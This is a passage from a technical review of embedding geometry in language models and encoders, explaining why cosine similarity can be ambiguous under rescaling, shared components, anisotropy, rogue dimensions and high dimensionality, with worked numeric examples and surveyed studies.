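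A language model has the same freedom at its output. The score for each token is the dot product of the final internal state with that token's unembedding. If every state is multiplied by an invertible matrix and every unembedding by that matrix's inverse transpose, the scores stay the same, and so do the probabilities. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) states this as a theorem.

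In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the final internal states of small, trained image classifiers by an invertible matrix and adjusted the last layer's weights to compensate, which left every prediction unchanged. In one test, on a network trained to sort photographs into ten classes, the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others. The cosines changed by only 0.08 on average, but about 37% of the images got a different nearest neighbour. A small change can reorder neighbours when several candidates have almost the same cosine.

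Cain chose these matrices himself, so his experiment doesn't show that two training runs would differ this much. He also notes that larger models have normalisation layers and other structure that may narrow the choice of matrices. Trained coordinates can also carry information. In Kozlowski and colleagues' steering study, cosines between directions predicted the side effects of changing an embedding.

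Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the freedom goes no further than this for the internal states. If two softmax classifiers always give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map turns the final states of one into those of the other. The proof is short. Let f(x) be the final state for input x, with M numbers, and let g(a) be the unembedding of token a. In the ratio of two probabilities the softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

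log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b))

If a second model with states f′ and unembeddings g′ gives the same probabilities, then

f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b))

Now take M pairs of tokens whose differences are linearly independent in both models, which means that no difference is a combination of the others. Make these differences the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

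f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ f′(x)

The matrix in front of f′(x) is the same for every input, so it is a single linear map. The argument holds only if there are at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, easily meets this condition because it has 768 numbers per state and about 50,000 tokens.

To test this on real models, Roeder and colleagues gave about 2,000 sentences to four sizes of GPT-2 and looked for linear maps between their states. States from the final layer matched better than those from three earlier layers, as expected from the theorem, which covers only the final layer. The match was inexact, also as expected, because the four models give different probabilities.

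Two models can give almost the same probabilities even when no linear map relates their states. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, constructed pairs of such models whose probabilities become as close as one likes. They used very long unembeddings, so that each model puts nearly all the probability on one token. Rearranging which tokens lie near each other then affects only probabilities that are almost zero. The researchers also found substantial differences between real image classifiers that performed about equally well. For such models, two sets of cosines may differ by more than a linear map could explain.

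*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models' scores going into the softmax are close, their internal representations must be similar too. Scores are a stricter test than probabilities because a token's probability can fall from one in a million to one in a billion with almost no effect on the usual measure of difference between distributions, while its score changes by about 7. In the paper's experiments on training small models to imitate a large one, those trained to match its scores kept more of its internal structure than those trained to match its probabilities.

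### Adding one vector to every unembedding

Roeder and colleagues also stated that an invertible linear map relates the two models' unembeddings. This is incomplete, because adding the same vector to every unembedding also leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) used this to show that the cosine between two unembeddings, taken alone, gives no information about the probabilities.

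Let h be the model's final state, uᵢ the unembedding of token i and v the vector to add. The new probability of token i is

exp(h · (uᵢ + v)) / Σⱼ exp(h · (uⱼ + v)) = exp(h · v) exp(h · uᵢ) / [exp(h · v) Σⱼ exp(h · uⱼ)]

The factor exp(h · v) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and leaves the probability unchanged for every state h.

For example, the unembeddings (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) to both turns them into (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which point in opposite directions. Adding (−1.25, −0.25) instead gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), which point in the same direction. To check the probabilities, suppose a third token has the unembedding (0, 0) and the state is (2, 1).

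| Vector added | Scores of the three tokens | Probabilities | Cosine of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5, 2, 0 | 59%, 36%, 5% | 0.8 |
| (−0.75, −0.75) | 0.25, −0.25, −2.25 | 59%, 36%, 5% | −1 |
| (−1.25, −0.25) | −0.25, −0.75, −2.75 | 59%, 36%, 5% | 1 |

The same construction works for any two different unembeddings u and w. Adding −(u + w)/2 turns them into (u − w)/2 and (w − u)/2, whose cosine is −1. Adding (w − 3u)/2 turns them into (w − u)/2 and 3(w − u)/2, whose cosine is 1. A researcher who finds that two tokens have a cosine of 0.8 could therefore build a model that behaves identically but gives them a cosine of −1.

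Centring the unembeddings, by subtracting their mean from each of them, removes any vector that someone has added to all of them, but it doesn't remove the freedom to apply an invertible matrix. For example, the four vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a mean of zero. Doubling the first number in each keeps the mean at zero but changes the cosine between the first two from 0 to 0.6.

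Requiring every unembedding to have length one as well doesn't make cosine a guide to probability either. Take these four tokens, which have a mean of zero and a length of one (after rounding):

| Token | Unembedding | Cosine with token 1 | Score for the state (50, 0) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.995) | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.995) | −0.98 | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | (−0.1, 0.995) | 0.98 | −5 | 0.002% |
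| 4 | (−0.1, −0.995) | −1 | −5 | 0.002% |

The unembeddings of tokens 1 and 2 point in nearly opposite directions, but the two tokens share almost all the probability. Token 3's unembedding points almost the same way as token 1's, but token 3 gets almost no probability. This happens because the probabilities also depend on the internal state, which here lies along the first axis. The unembeddings have small components along that axis, so their cosines depend mostly on the second.

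The differences between unembeddings contain information about what a model can predict. Token a scores higher than token b exactly when h · (uₐ − u_b) is positive, so the differences determine which rankings of the tokens are possible. Adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves these differences unchanged. Nielsen and Grivas (2026) proved in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* that the possible rankings can be worked out from the cosines between all such differences, but not from the cosines between the unembeddings themselves.

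Suppose three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third token's score is the sum of the other two, so it ranks first whenever both of those are positive. If its unembedding is (0.5, 0.5) instead, every cosine between the tokens stays the same, but its score is now the average of the other two and can never exceed both. The cosines between differences of unembeddings do change, but they determine only which rankings some state could produce, and a trained model may never reach that state.

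The result is different for a sigmoid classifier, which decides separately whether each label applies, so an image can be both "beach" and "dog". A label applies when its dot product with the state is positive, which depends on the direction of the label's vector but not its length. Nielsen and Grivas showed that, for such a classifier, the ordinary cosines between labels do determine which combinations of labels the model can assign.

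### Does training at unit length solve the problem?

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts Steck and colleagues' mathematics but blames the training objective instead of cosine. It proposes requiring every item embedding to have length one throughout training. Stretching the space would usually change some of these lengths, so the constraint rules out most stretches. Scaling the vectors to length one after training is not enough, because their directions already depend on the arbitrary stretch D.

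His proof considers the same diagonal rescalings as Steck and colleagues. Suppose an item vector b has length one and still has length one after one multiplies its numbers by the factors 1/dᵢ. Subtracting one squared length from the other gives

Σᵢ (1/dᵢ² − 1) bᵢ² = 0

Bouhsine's conclusion that b must be zero in every position where dᵢ differs from 1 doesn't follow, because a positive term can cancel a negative one. For example, the two films from the first example, scaled to length one, are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first number of each by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5), which still have length one but now have a cosine of 0.5. Dividing the corresponding numbers in the user vectors by the same factors keeps the predictions the same.

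This exception depends on the coincidence that both films have the same squared numbers. Each item adds one equation of the kind above, and there are k unknown factors. If at least k items are in general position, meaning without such coincidences, the only solution is to leave every factor at 1. A catalogue of thousands of films with 50 numbers each would almost certainly meet this condition, so Bouhsine's conclusion holds in practice for diagonal rescalings, even though his proof has a gap.

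Language models and word2vec also allow general invertible matrices, and ruling those out takes many more vectors because the number of unknowns rises from k to k(k + 1)/2. If a set of vectors spans the space but has fewer than k(k + 1)/2 members, some matrix will keep all their lengths at one while changing some of their cosines. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 unembeddings and would need at least 295,296. Requiring its unembeddings to have length one would therefore not make their cosines unique, unless its internal states had to meet a similar requirement.

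The arbitrary rescaling that Steck and colleagues found is not a good reason to distrust an encoder with contrastive training. Such encoders commonly scale both vectors in each pair to length one before computing the loss, so the loss depends directly on the cosines that a search engine will later use. They can also produce vectors for an unlimited number of texts. The rescaling is still a good reason to distrust cosines from a recommender trained on dot products, as Bouhsine himself says. A user can't tell the two cases apart by checking that the vectors have length one, because a program can scale a recommender's vectors to that length after training.

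Bouhsine also writes that the cosines of sentence encoders trained this way "reflect genuine semantic relationships", but his argument shows at most that the cosines are unique. A unique cosine can measure anything the training pairs have in common. If an engineer paired texts by length, training on the sphere would give unique cosines that didn't measure meaning. Removing the arbitrary part of a score is necessary before interpreting it, but the interpretation needs separate evidence.

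### The causal inner product

Most language models are already trained, so researchers can't add a constraint to the training objective, but they can choose a different measure of closeness. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product ("inner product" is the general term for measures like the dot product).

Park and colleagues start from concepts with two values, such as male and female, and represent each concept as a direction between unembeddings, for example from "king" to "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Sex and language are separable, since English and French each have a word for a king and a word for a queen. Park and colleagues require their similarity measure to put the directions of separable concepts at right angles. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using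 Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the measure also converts a direction between unembeddings into a matching direction for internal states. Adding the matching direction to a state should make the model more likely to produce "queen" than "king" without affecting whether it answers in English or French.

In practice, researchers compute the measure from the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, Σ, which records how much the unembeddings vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The formula, as *Concepts Whisper* (2026) gives it, is

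⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to whitening the vectors (multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2)) and then taking their ordinary dot product. Whitening shrinks the directions in which the unembeddings vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, so that the variance is equal in all directions.

The formula removes the freedom to apply an invertible matrix. If someone multiplies every unembedding by a matrix H, the covariance becomes HΣHᵀ, and the new measure is

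(Hu)ᵀ (HΣHᵀ)⁻¹ (Hv) = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

For example, the unembeddings (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a variance of 1 in each position. Doubling the first number in each raises that position's variance to 4 and the cosine between the first two unembeddings from 0 to 0.6. Whitening divides the first number by 2 again and returns the cosine to 0. Adding the same vector to every unembedding also has no effect if one subtracts the mean when computing Σ and applies the measure to differences between unembeddings. *Concepts Whisper* does not subtract the mean, so its Σ still depends on such a vector.

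Evidence is mixed on whether the resulting scores are more meaningful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) provides some evidence that they are. It trained a network to break unembeddings down into features, such as one that responds to words about royalty. The features were coherent after whitening but had no obvious meaning without it.

Park and colleagues found that separable concepts are nearly at right angles under their measure. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the result would be much the same if the measure captured nothing about concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits this objection to Golechha and Nandi and concludes that it weakened the original claim. *Concepts Whisper* also found no benefit from whitening in one of its tests, across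 17 models and four language pairs.

Another difficulty is choosing the covariance matrix. Σ changes with the set of tokens a researcher includes, and a model's vocabulary contains many rare word fragments that may deserve less weight than common words. One can also whiten with the covariance of the internal states, as Cain suggests. No invertible matrix can change the resulting similarity scores either, but they differ from those computed with Σ. If one whitens the states and adjusts the unembeddings to compensate, the dot product of two unembeddings becomes the covariance of the two tokens' output scores across the inputs, which is high when the same texts raise both scores. This may be useful for finding which tokens the model treats alike, while the causal inner product is meant for separating one concept from another.

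## When a few directions dominate the similarity score

Cosine similarity can also mislead without any rescaling. If all of a model's vectors share a large component, they point in roughly the same direction, and any two of them have a high cosine regardless of what they represent.

The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (0, 0, 2) to both gives (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). Their dot product is 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. Even the opposite vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 after the same addition.

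In general, if the original vectors have length one and the shared component has length s and is at right angles to them, a cosine of c becomes

(c + s²) / (1 + s²)

With s = 2, the range from −1 to 1 shrinks to 0.6 to 1. The order of the pairs stays the same, so search results and Spearman correlations don't change. But a rule such as "treat texts as similar above 0.7" now accepts every pair whose original cosine was above −0.5.

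The order can also change if the original vectors differ in length. Suppose a query is (1, 0) and two documents are (3, 0) and (0, 0.2), with cosines of 1 and 0 to the query. Appending a third coordinate of 2 to all three vectors changes these cosines to 0.87 and 0.89. The unrelated document now ranks first because its vector consists almost entirely of the shared component.

Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy. They use the word both when vectors cluster around a common direction and when their variance is concentrated in a few directions. A model can have either problem without the other, and the two distort similarity scores in different ways.

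### The average cosine between random vectors

A short calculation shows how high the cosine between two random vectors will be. Let m be the centroid, the mean of all the vectors, and write two of them as x = m + a and y = m + b. Their dot product is

x · y = ‖m‖² + m · a + m · b + a · b

The deviations a and b average to zero, so over many random pairs only ‖m‖² remains. Similarly, the squared length of a vector averages ‖m‖² + r², where r is the typical distance from the centroid (more exactly, r² is the mean squared distance). If the lengths don't vary much, dividing one by the other gives

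mean cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + r²)

The blog post *Mapping the semantic void* measured both quantities for GPT-J, an open language model with 50,257 token embeddings of 4,096 numbers each. Most of these embeddings have a length close to 2. Their centroid is 1.718 from the origin, and their average distance from the centroid is 1.003, with most between 0.9 and 1.1. With these two distances squared, the formula gives an average cosine between two random tokens of 2.95/(2.95 + 1.01), or about 0.75.

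A cosine of 0.8 between two GPT-J tokens is therefore barely above average. If both tokens are at the typical distance from the centroid, subtracting the centroid from both lowers their cosine to 0.21. Even two tokens on exactly opposite sides of the centroid would have a cosine of about 0.49.

Token embeddings in newer models mostly have a much smaller shared component. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3-Base, 0.02 for Qwen3-32B, 0.06 for Gemma-3-1B and 0.13 for Llama-3.2-1B. The exception among its six models is the very small SmolLM2-135M, at 0.45.

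The remaining model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, has a centroid 21.99 from the origin, and the paper calls it about 60 times more anisotropic than most of the others. But its average cosine is only 0.05. In the formula, the centroid's length matters only relative to r, the tokens' distance from the centroid, and an average cosine of 0.05 implies that r is about 96. Multiplying every vector by 100 would make the centroid 100 times as long without changing any cosine. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) avoids this dependence on scale by dividing the centroid's length by the average length of the vectors. For GPT-J that ratio is about 0.86, and its square is roughly the average cosine.

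### Narrow cones and rogue dimensions

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found a shared component, the centroid, in every set of word vectors they tested. Its length was up to about half that of the average vector. After they subtracted it, much of what remained lay in about 8 of 300 dimensions, and the top two directions largely tracked how common a word was. Removing the centroid and the top two or three directions raised the correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999 from 40.8 to 45.0 for GloVe vectors and from 44.2 to 45.1 for word2vec vectors. But on one small test set, the GloVe score fell from 77.0 to 74.4.

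*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) extended this work to the internal states of three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. To interpret a score, he subtracted the average for random pairs in the same layer. For example, if a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than unrelated words are, although 0.95 alone would look like evidence that context hardly affects them.

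In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced the cone effect to a handful of positions in the vector rather than to narrowness across the whole space. Cosine is a sum with one term for each position, so they could calculate how much each position contributed to the average similarity. In two late layers of the model XLNet, a single position out of 768 contributed over 99%. In its final layer, the dominant position had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. They called such positions rogue dimensions.

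In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, a few rogue dimensions determined which tokens looked similar. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most dominant dimensions and compared the new cosines with the old ones. In XLNet, the cosines without the top dimension explained only 3% of the variance in the originals. In GPT-2, they explained 82% after one dimension was removed and 23% after three were. A rogue dimension with the same value for every token would instead have raised all the cosines without changing which pairs scored higher than others.

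Those dimensions mostly reflected punctuation and a token's place in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens was above 0.99 when both came at the very start of a text, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

They also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine had almost no effect. The mismatch between influence on cosine and effect on predictions was smaller for BERT. Rogue dimensions can still matter to a model, since Olga Kovaleva and colleagues found outlier dimensions in BERT whose removal harms it.

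Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel cite explanations based on word frequency, the scaling factors in normalisation layers and how models encode position. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that grammar favours a few dominant directions and that training amplifies them.

### Frequent words

Word frequency can make cosine similarity too high or too low. In static word vectors such as word2vec's, words of similar frequency have higher cosines than their meanings warrant, according to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016). In BERT's internal states, cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words.

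Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues showed this in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), using 5,423 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. They counted a word as having the same sense in both sentences if its two vectors had a cosine of at least 0.8, the cut-off that worked best on the training data. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% met the cosine cut-off. Even among pairs that people had labelled "same", cosine fell as word frequency rose, so the effect isn't only due to common words having more senses.

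One likely reason is that a frequent word's vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, the researchers took ten occurrences and found the smallest ball containing all ten vectors. The ball's radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

Zhou and colleagues tried a simple correction, adding frequency to the cosine and other features they used to predict human ratings on another dataset, but it raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a method that discounts the lengths of frequent words' vectors when computing the cosine, and reports that this resolves the underestimation.

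### When another measure beats cosine

If a few large numbers can dominate a cosine, a measure that gives them less weight might do better. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested this with 19 encoders, 19 similarity measures and 7 datasets. The encoders had between 22 million and 7 billion parameters. Ten were trained contrastively, and the other nine, such as GPT-2, were not. Three datasets contained graded similarity ratings, two had labels for whether sentences were paraphrases, and two had labels for whether one sentence implied another.

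For each encoder, Parupudi calculated the share of total variance in the single position that varied most. He called the nine encoders with a share above 1% "crowded" and the other ten "well spread". The table gives average Spearman correlations with the human labels.

| Encoders | Cosine | Average gain from the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 well spread | 0.602 | 0.001 |
| 9 crowded | 0.324 | 0.055 |

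On crowded encoders, the best alternative beat cosine in 87% of the combinations of encoder and dataset. Spearman correlation between the numbers in the two vectors improved on cosine the most, by an average of 0.053. Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between matching numbers, gained 0.028. Euclidean distance, which gives large differences more weight by squaring them, did slightly worse than cosine.

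A small example shows why ranks help. The vector (100, 1, 2, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.9996 with (100, 3, 2, 1) and 0.989 with (20, 1, 2, 3). The first pair scores higher because the first number outweighs the rest, even though the three small numbers are in reverse order. The rank-based measure gives 0.2 for the first pair and 1 for the second, where the order is the same.

The variance share also predicted how much an encoder would gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across all 19. The ordinary correlation was higher, at 0.95, but partly because of GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one position and a gain of 0.148. Without GPT-2, the ordinary correlation was 0.91. Two encoders with about seven billion parameters gained 0.067 and 0.004, so model size did not explain the results. Vector length did not explain them either, since scaling every vector to length one changed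 the average gain by less than 0.001.

Concentrated variance is a better sign that cosine similarity may be unreliable than a high average cosine is. In the encoder E5-large, random sentences have an average cosine of 0.70, but the most variable position in its vectors holds only 0.2% of the variance, and cosine works as well as any alternative. Mistral-7B has a lower average, 0.47, but its variance is concentrated in a few positions. E5-large's average is high because its vectors share a large constant component, which mostly doesn't change how pairs rank by similarity. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore reports both the average cosine and IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance fills the space.

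Parupudi then removed the directions with the most variance to see whether they were the cause. On crowded encoders, removing the top ten raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the alternatives' advantage by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut that advantage by only 10%. On well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, so those directions carried useful information.

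This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem, but not conclusive, because removing a direction also removes anything else the model encodes there. Parupudi also had only one encoder that was well spread but bad at the tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of crowding from that of general weakness. His texts were short and mostly English.

Two encoders had a geometry that did not match their training. E5-Mistral's vectors are crowded together despite its contrastive training, and other measures beat cosine on them. Multilingual BERT's vectors are well spread although it is a plain language model, and the other measures don't improve on cosine there. Parupudi concludes that geometry, not training, determines which measure works. Two exceptions are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that someone choosing a measure should check the vectors instead of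 relying on how the model was trained.

The rank-based measure also has a weakness that cosine lacks, because rotating the whole space mixes the positions together and changes their ranks but leaves every cosine unchanged. The measure probably works because these models happen to concentrate their variance in individual positions.

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) proposes another order-based measure, with smaller gains. The measure divides the dot product by the largest value the same numbers could produce in any order, or by the lowest if the dot product is negative. It beat cosine in 71 of 77 combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain was only 0.29 points out of 100. Someone using a crowded encoder has far more to gain by switching to an encoder trained for similarity. Even after Parupudi's repair, cosine scored 0.417 on crowded encoders, well below its 0.602 on well-spread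 ones.

### Closeness and performance on linguistic tasks

Raw cosines can also be a poor guide to whether two vectors hold the same information. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, used BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra to represent each sentence in three ways: the average of its tokens' final states, the state of a special marker token that stands for the whole sentence, and the state of one random token. If closeness indicates shared information, close vectors should perform similarly.

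They tested the vectors on 216 tasks about grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning, with a simple linear classifier for each. In Electra, the average and the marker were nearly at right angles but performed about equally well on grammar and meaning. The random token was close to the average but did much worse. RoBERTa showed the opposite mismatch, because its average and marker were close together but performed very differently. On one task about agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "these dogs", the scores were:

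| Model | Average of tokens | Marker token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra | 0.973 | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| RoBERTa | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.514 |

Vectors at right angles might contain the same information in different forms. To test this, Nastase and Merlo trained a small network to recognise a sentence's sequence of phrases from one kind of vector, then tried it on the others. The network still worked for BERT and Electra, so their vectors encoded this information in much the same way despite their low cosines. For DeBERTa, the network did not learn the task well even on the kind of vector it was trained on.

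Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of positions, which cosine doesn't pick out. A component shared by all vectors of one kind could produce the same pattern. Suppose a singular sentence has the average vector (10, 0, 1) and the marker vector (0, 10, 1), and a plural sentence has (10, 0, −1) and (0, 10, −1). The two vectors for the same sentence have a cosine of 0.01, while the average vectors for the two sentences have a cosine of 0.98. A classifier that uses only the third number gets every case right. Comparing the cosines after subtracting each kind of vector's own centroid would help decide between the two explanations.

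The study used models that had not been trained for similarity, and it compared different vectors for the same sentence. It therefore gives no direct evidence about whether an encoder built for search places sentences with different meanings close together.

### How token count affects comparisons between languages

Averaging a text's token vectors, as many researchers do, makes the shared component more dominant. The component is the same in every token, so it survives the averaging, while the differences between tokens partly cancel out. If the deviations are independent, averaging n tokens divides r² by n. For two texts with n₁ and n₂ tokens, the formula for the mean cosine becomes

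mean cosine ≈ 1 / √[(1 + ρ/n₁)(1 + ρ/n₂)], where ρ = r²/‖m‖²

For GPT-J's token embeddings, ρ is about 0.34, so the average cosine similarity rises from 0.75 between two random tokens to 0.97 between two averages of ten random tokens.

Mitra and Kumar (2026) derived this formula in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* and confirmed it with random vectors for which ρ was about 41. At that value, the formula gives a cosine of 0.71 between two averages of 100 vectors each, and 0.79 if one of the averages contains 333 vectors instead. Because the vectors are random and carry no meaning, the increase comes entirely from the number of vectors averaged.

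This matters because some claims that language models "think in English" or process other programming languages through Python rest on cosines between averaged states. Mitra and Kumar gave four code models 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each, they measured how much closer the other languages were to Python than to one another. The ratio between the solutions' token counts explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this figure. In Mistral-7B, the token-count ratio explained 23% of the variation in cosines between English and French sentences and 33% between English and German.

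Mitra and Kumar infer that Python's short token sequences make it look closer to the other languages than it is. Their formula implies the reverse, because shorter texts have lower cosines with everything. Length is clearly a confound in these comparisons, but it should make Python look less central, so it doesn't explain a finding that Python is central. They also say that the effect grows with anisotropy, but ρ, and with it the effect of length, is larger when the shared component is smaller. Lengthening both texts from 30 to 100 tokens raises the expected cosine from 0.42 to 0.71 when ρ is 41, but only from 0.989 to 0.997 when ρ is 0.34.

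Mitra and Kumar recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. It takes matched tokens in two texts and measures whether tokens that resemble each other in one text also do so in the other. With CKA, token counts explained under 1% of the variation for English with French or German. The average CKA score was 0.9997, which they take as a sign that the model represents the languages in nearly the same way. But the formula they give has no centring step, and without centring, a large shared component also pushes CKA towards 1. If their computation also omitted centring, the score is weak evidence that the representations are similar.

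Token counts can still affect similarity after the dominant directions are removed. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) removed the top directions from a translation model's embeddings, then compared words for the same concept across languages. Concepts whose words split into more tokens still had lower similarity. The averaging effect would raise their similarity, so token counts must also matter in some other way.

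### Centring, whitening and removing directions

Several corrections can reduce the influence of dominant directions, but each may discard something useful.

| Correction | What it does | What it may discard |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtracts the centroid from every vector | Whatever all the items in the sample have in common |
| Standardising | Centres, then divides each position by its standard deviation | Differences in importance between positions |
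| Removing top directions | Centres, then deletes the directions with the most variance | Any meaning those directions carry |
| Whitening | Centres, then equalises the variance in all directions | The distinction between strong directions and noise |

Centring brings the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors close to zero, so a score of 0.3 means that two texts are more alike than usual. The result depends on which vectors go into the centroid. If a hospital centres its encoder's vectors on its own archive, it removes much of the information that marks a text as medical. This makes patients' records easier to tell apart from each other but harder to tell apart from non-medical texts, such as recipes.

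Centring can't fix a position with a very large variance, because subtracting a constant leaves the variance unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centring improved agreement with human ratings in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardising worked best overall. After standardising, late layers matched human ratings about as well as middle layers, although earlier studies had concluded that late layers lose information about word meaning.

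To remove a direction, one takes a vector u of length one that points along it and replaces each vector x with

x − (x · u)u

Deciding how many directions to remove is difficult. Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about one for every hundred dimensions. When Timkey and van Schijndel followed this rule and removed seven from RoBERTa, similarity scores from its final layer still matched human ratings poorly, and removing only one worked better. For GPT-2's final layer, no number helped much. The top directions in word vectors also encode word frequency, which interferes with comparing meanings but helps distinguish a technical term from its everyday equivalent.

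Whitening, the method behind the causal inner product, changes the vectors the most, by giving every direction the same variance. If the vectors have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, whitening enlarges the weak direction a hundredfold relative to the strong one. This helps if the weak direction distinguishes meanings but does harm if it is noise. A similar step lowered agreement with human ratings in Kozlowski and colleagues' study. Whitening also needs a lot of data. With 4,096 or fewer vectors of 4,096 numbers each, at least one direction has no variance, so whitening would have to divide by zero.

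## What high dimension does to nearest neighbours

Centring removes the component that a set of vectors share, but a nearest neighbour can still be meaningless in high dimensions. If vectors with thousands of dimensions are picked at random, almost all pairs are nearly at right angles and about equally far apart. Each vector still has a nearest neighbour, even though the two are unrelated.

### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal

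Suppose we fill two vectors of d numbers with independent random draws that average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. Their dot product is the sum of d terms, each of which averages zero with a variance of σ⁴. Variances of independent terms add up, so the dot product has a standard deviation of σ²√d. Each vector's length is about σ√d, which makes the product of the two lengths about σ²d. A typical cosine therefore has a size of about

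σ²√d / (σ²d) = 1/√d

Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, sets out this derivation. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution for vectors with no preferred direction. The density at a cosine of z is proportional to

(1 − z²)^((d − 3)/2)

In three dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 is about six million times less likely than a cosine of 0. The standard deviation is 0.036, so about 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108.

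Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another, even in very large sets. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives how the smallest and largest angles among n random points behave. According to *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014), even these extremes approach 90° as the dimension d grows, provided log n grows more slowly than d. For example, 50,257 random vectors of 1,280 numbers form about 1.3 billion pairs, and the closest pair would have a cosine of only about 0.18. A model therefore has room for far more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions.

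### Lengths and distances fall in narrow bands

A vector's squared length is the sum of the squares of its d components. If the components are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, that sum has a mean of dσ² and a standard deviation of σ²√(2d). The length is therefore about σ√d, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2 however large d is. With σ = 1 and 4,096 dimensions, the length is about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Most of the points therefore lie in a thin shell, and almost none are near the centre.

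Distances between points behave the same way, because the difference between two random vectors is itself a random vector. The typical distance is σ√(2d), with a standard deviation of about σ. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, sampled 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions. Most were around 25 and none was below 20.

These bands explain a puzzle about GPT-J. *Mapping the semantic void* pictured the model's tokens in a ring where two spherical shells intersect, a larger one centred on the origin and a smaller one on the centroid. Commenters on the post pointed out that a single Gaussian cloud centred away from the origin gives the same distances from both points. To see why, let m be the centroid, a the deviation of one token from it, and p any fixed point:

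‖m + a − p‖² = ‖m − p‖² + ‖a‖² + 2(m − p) · a

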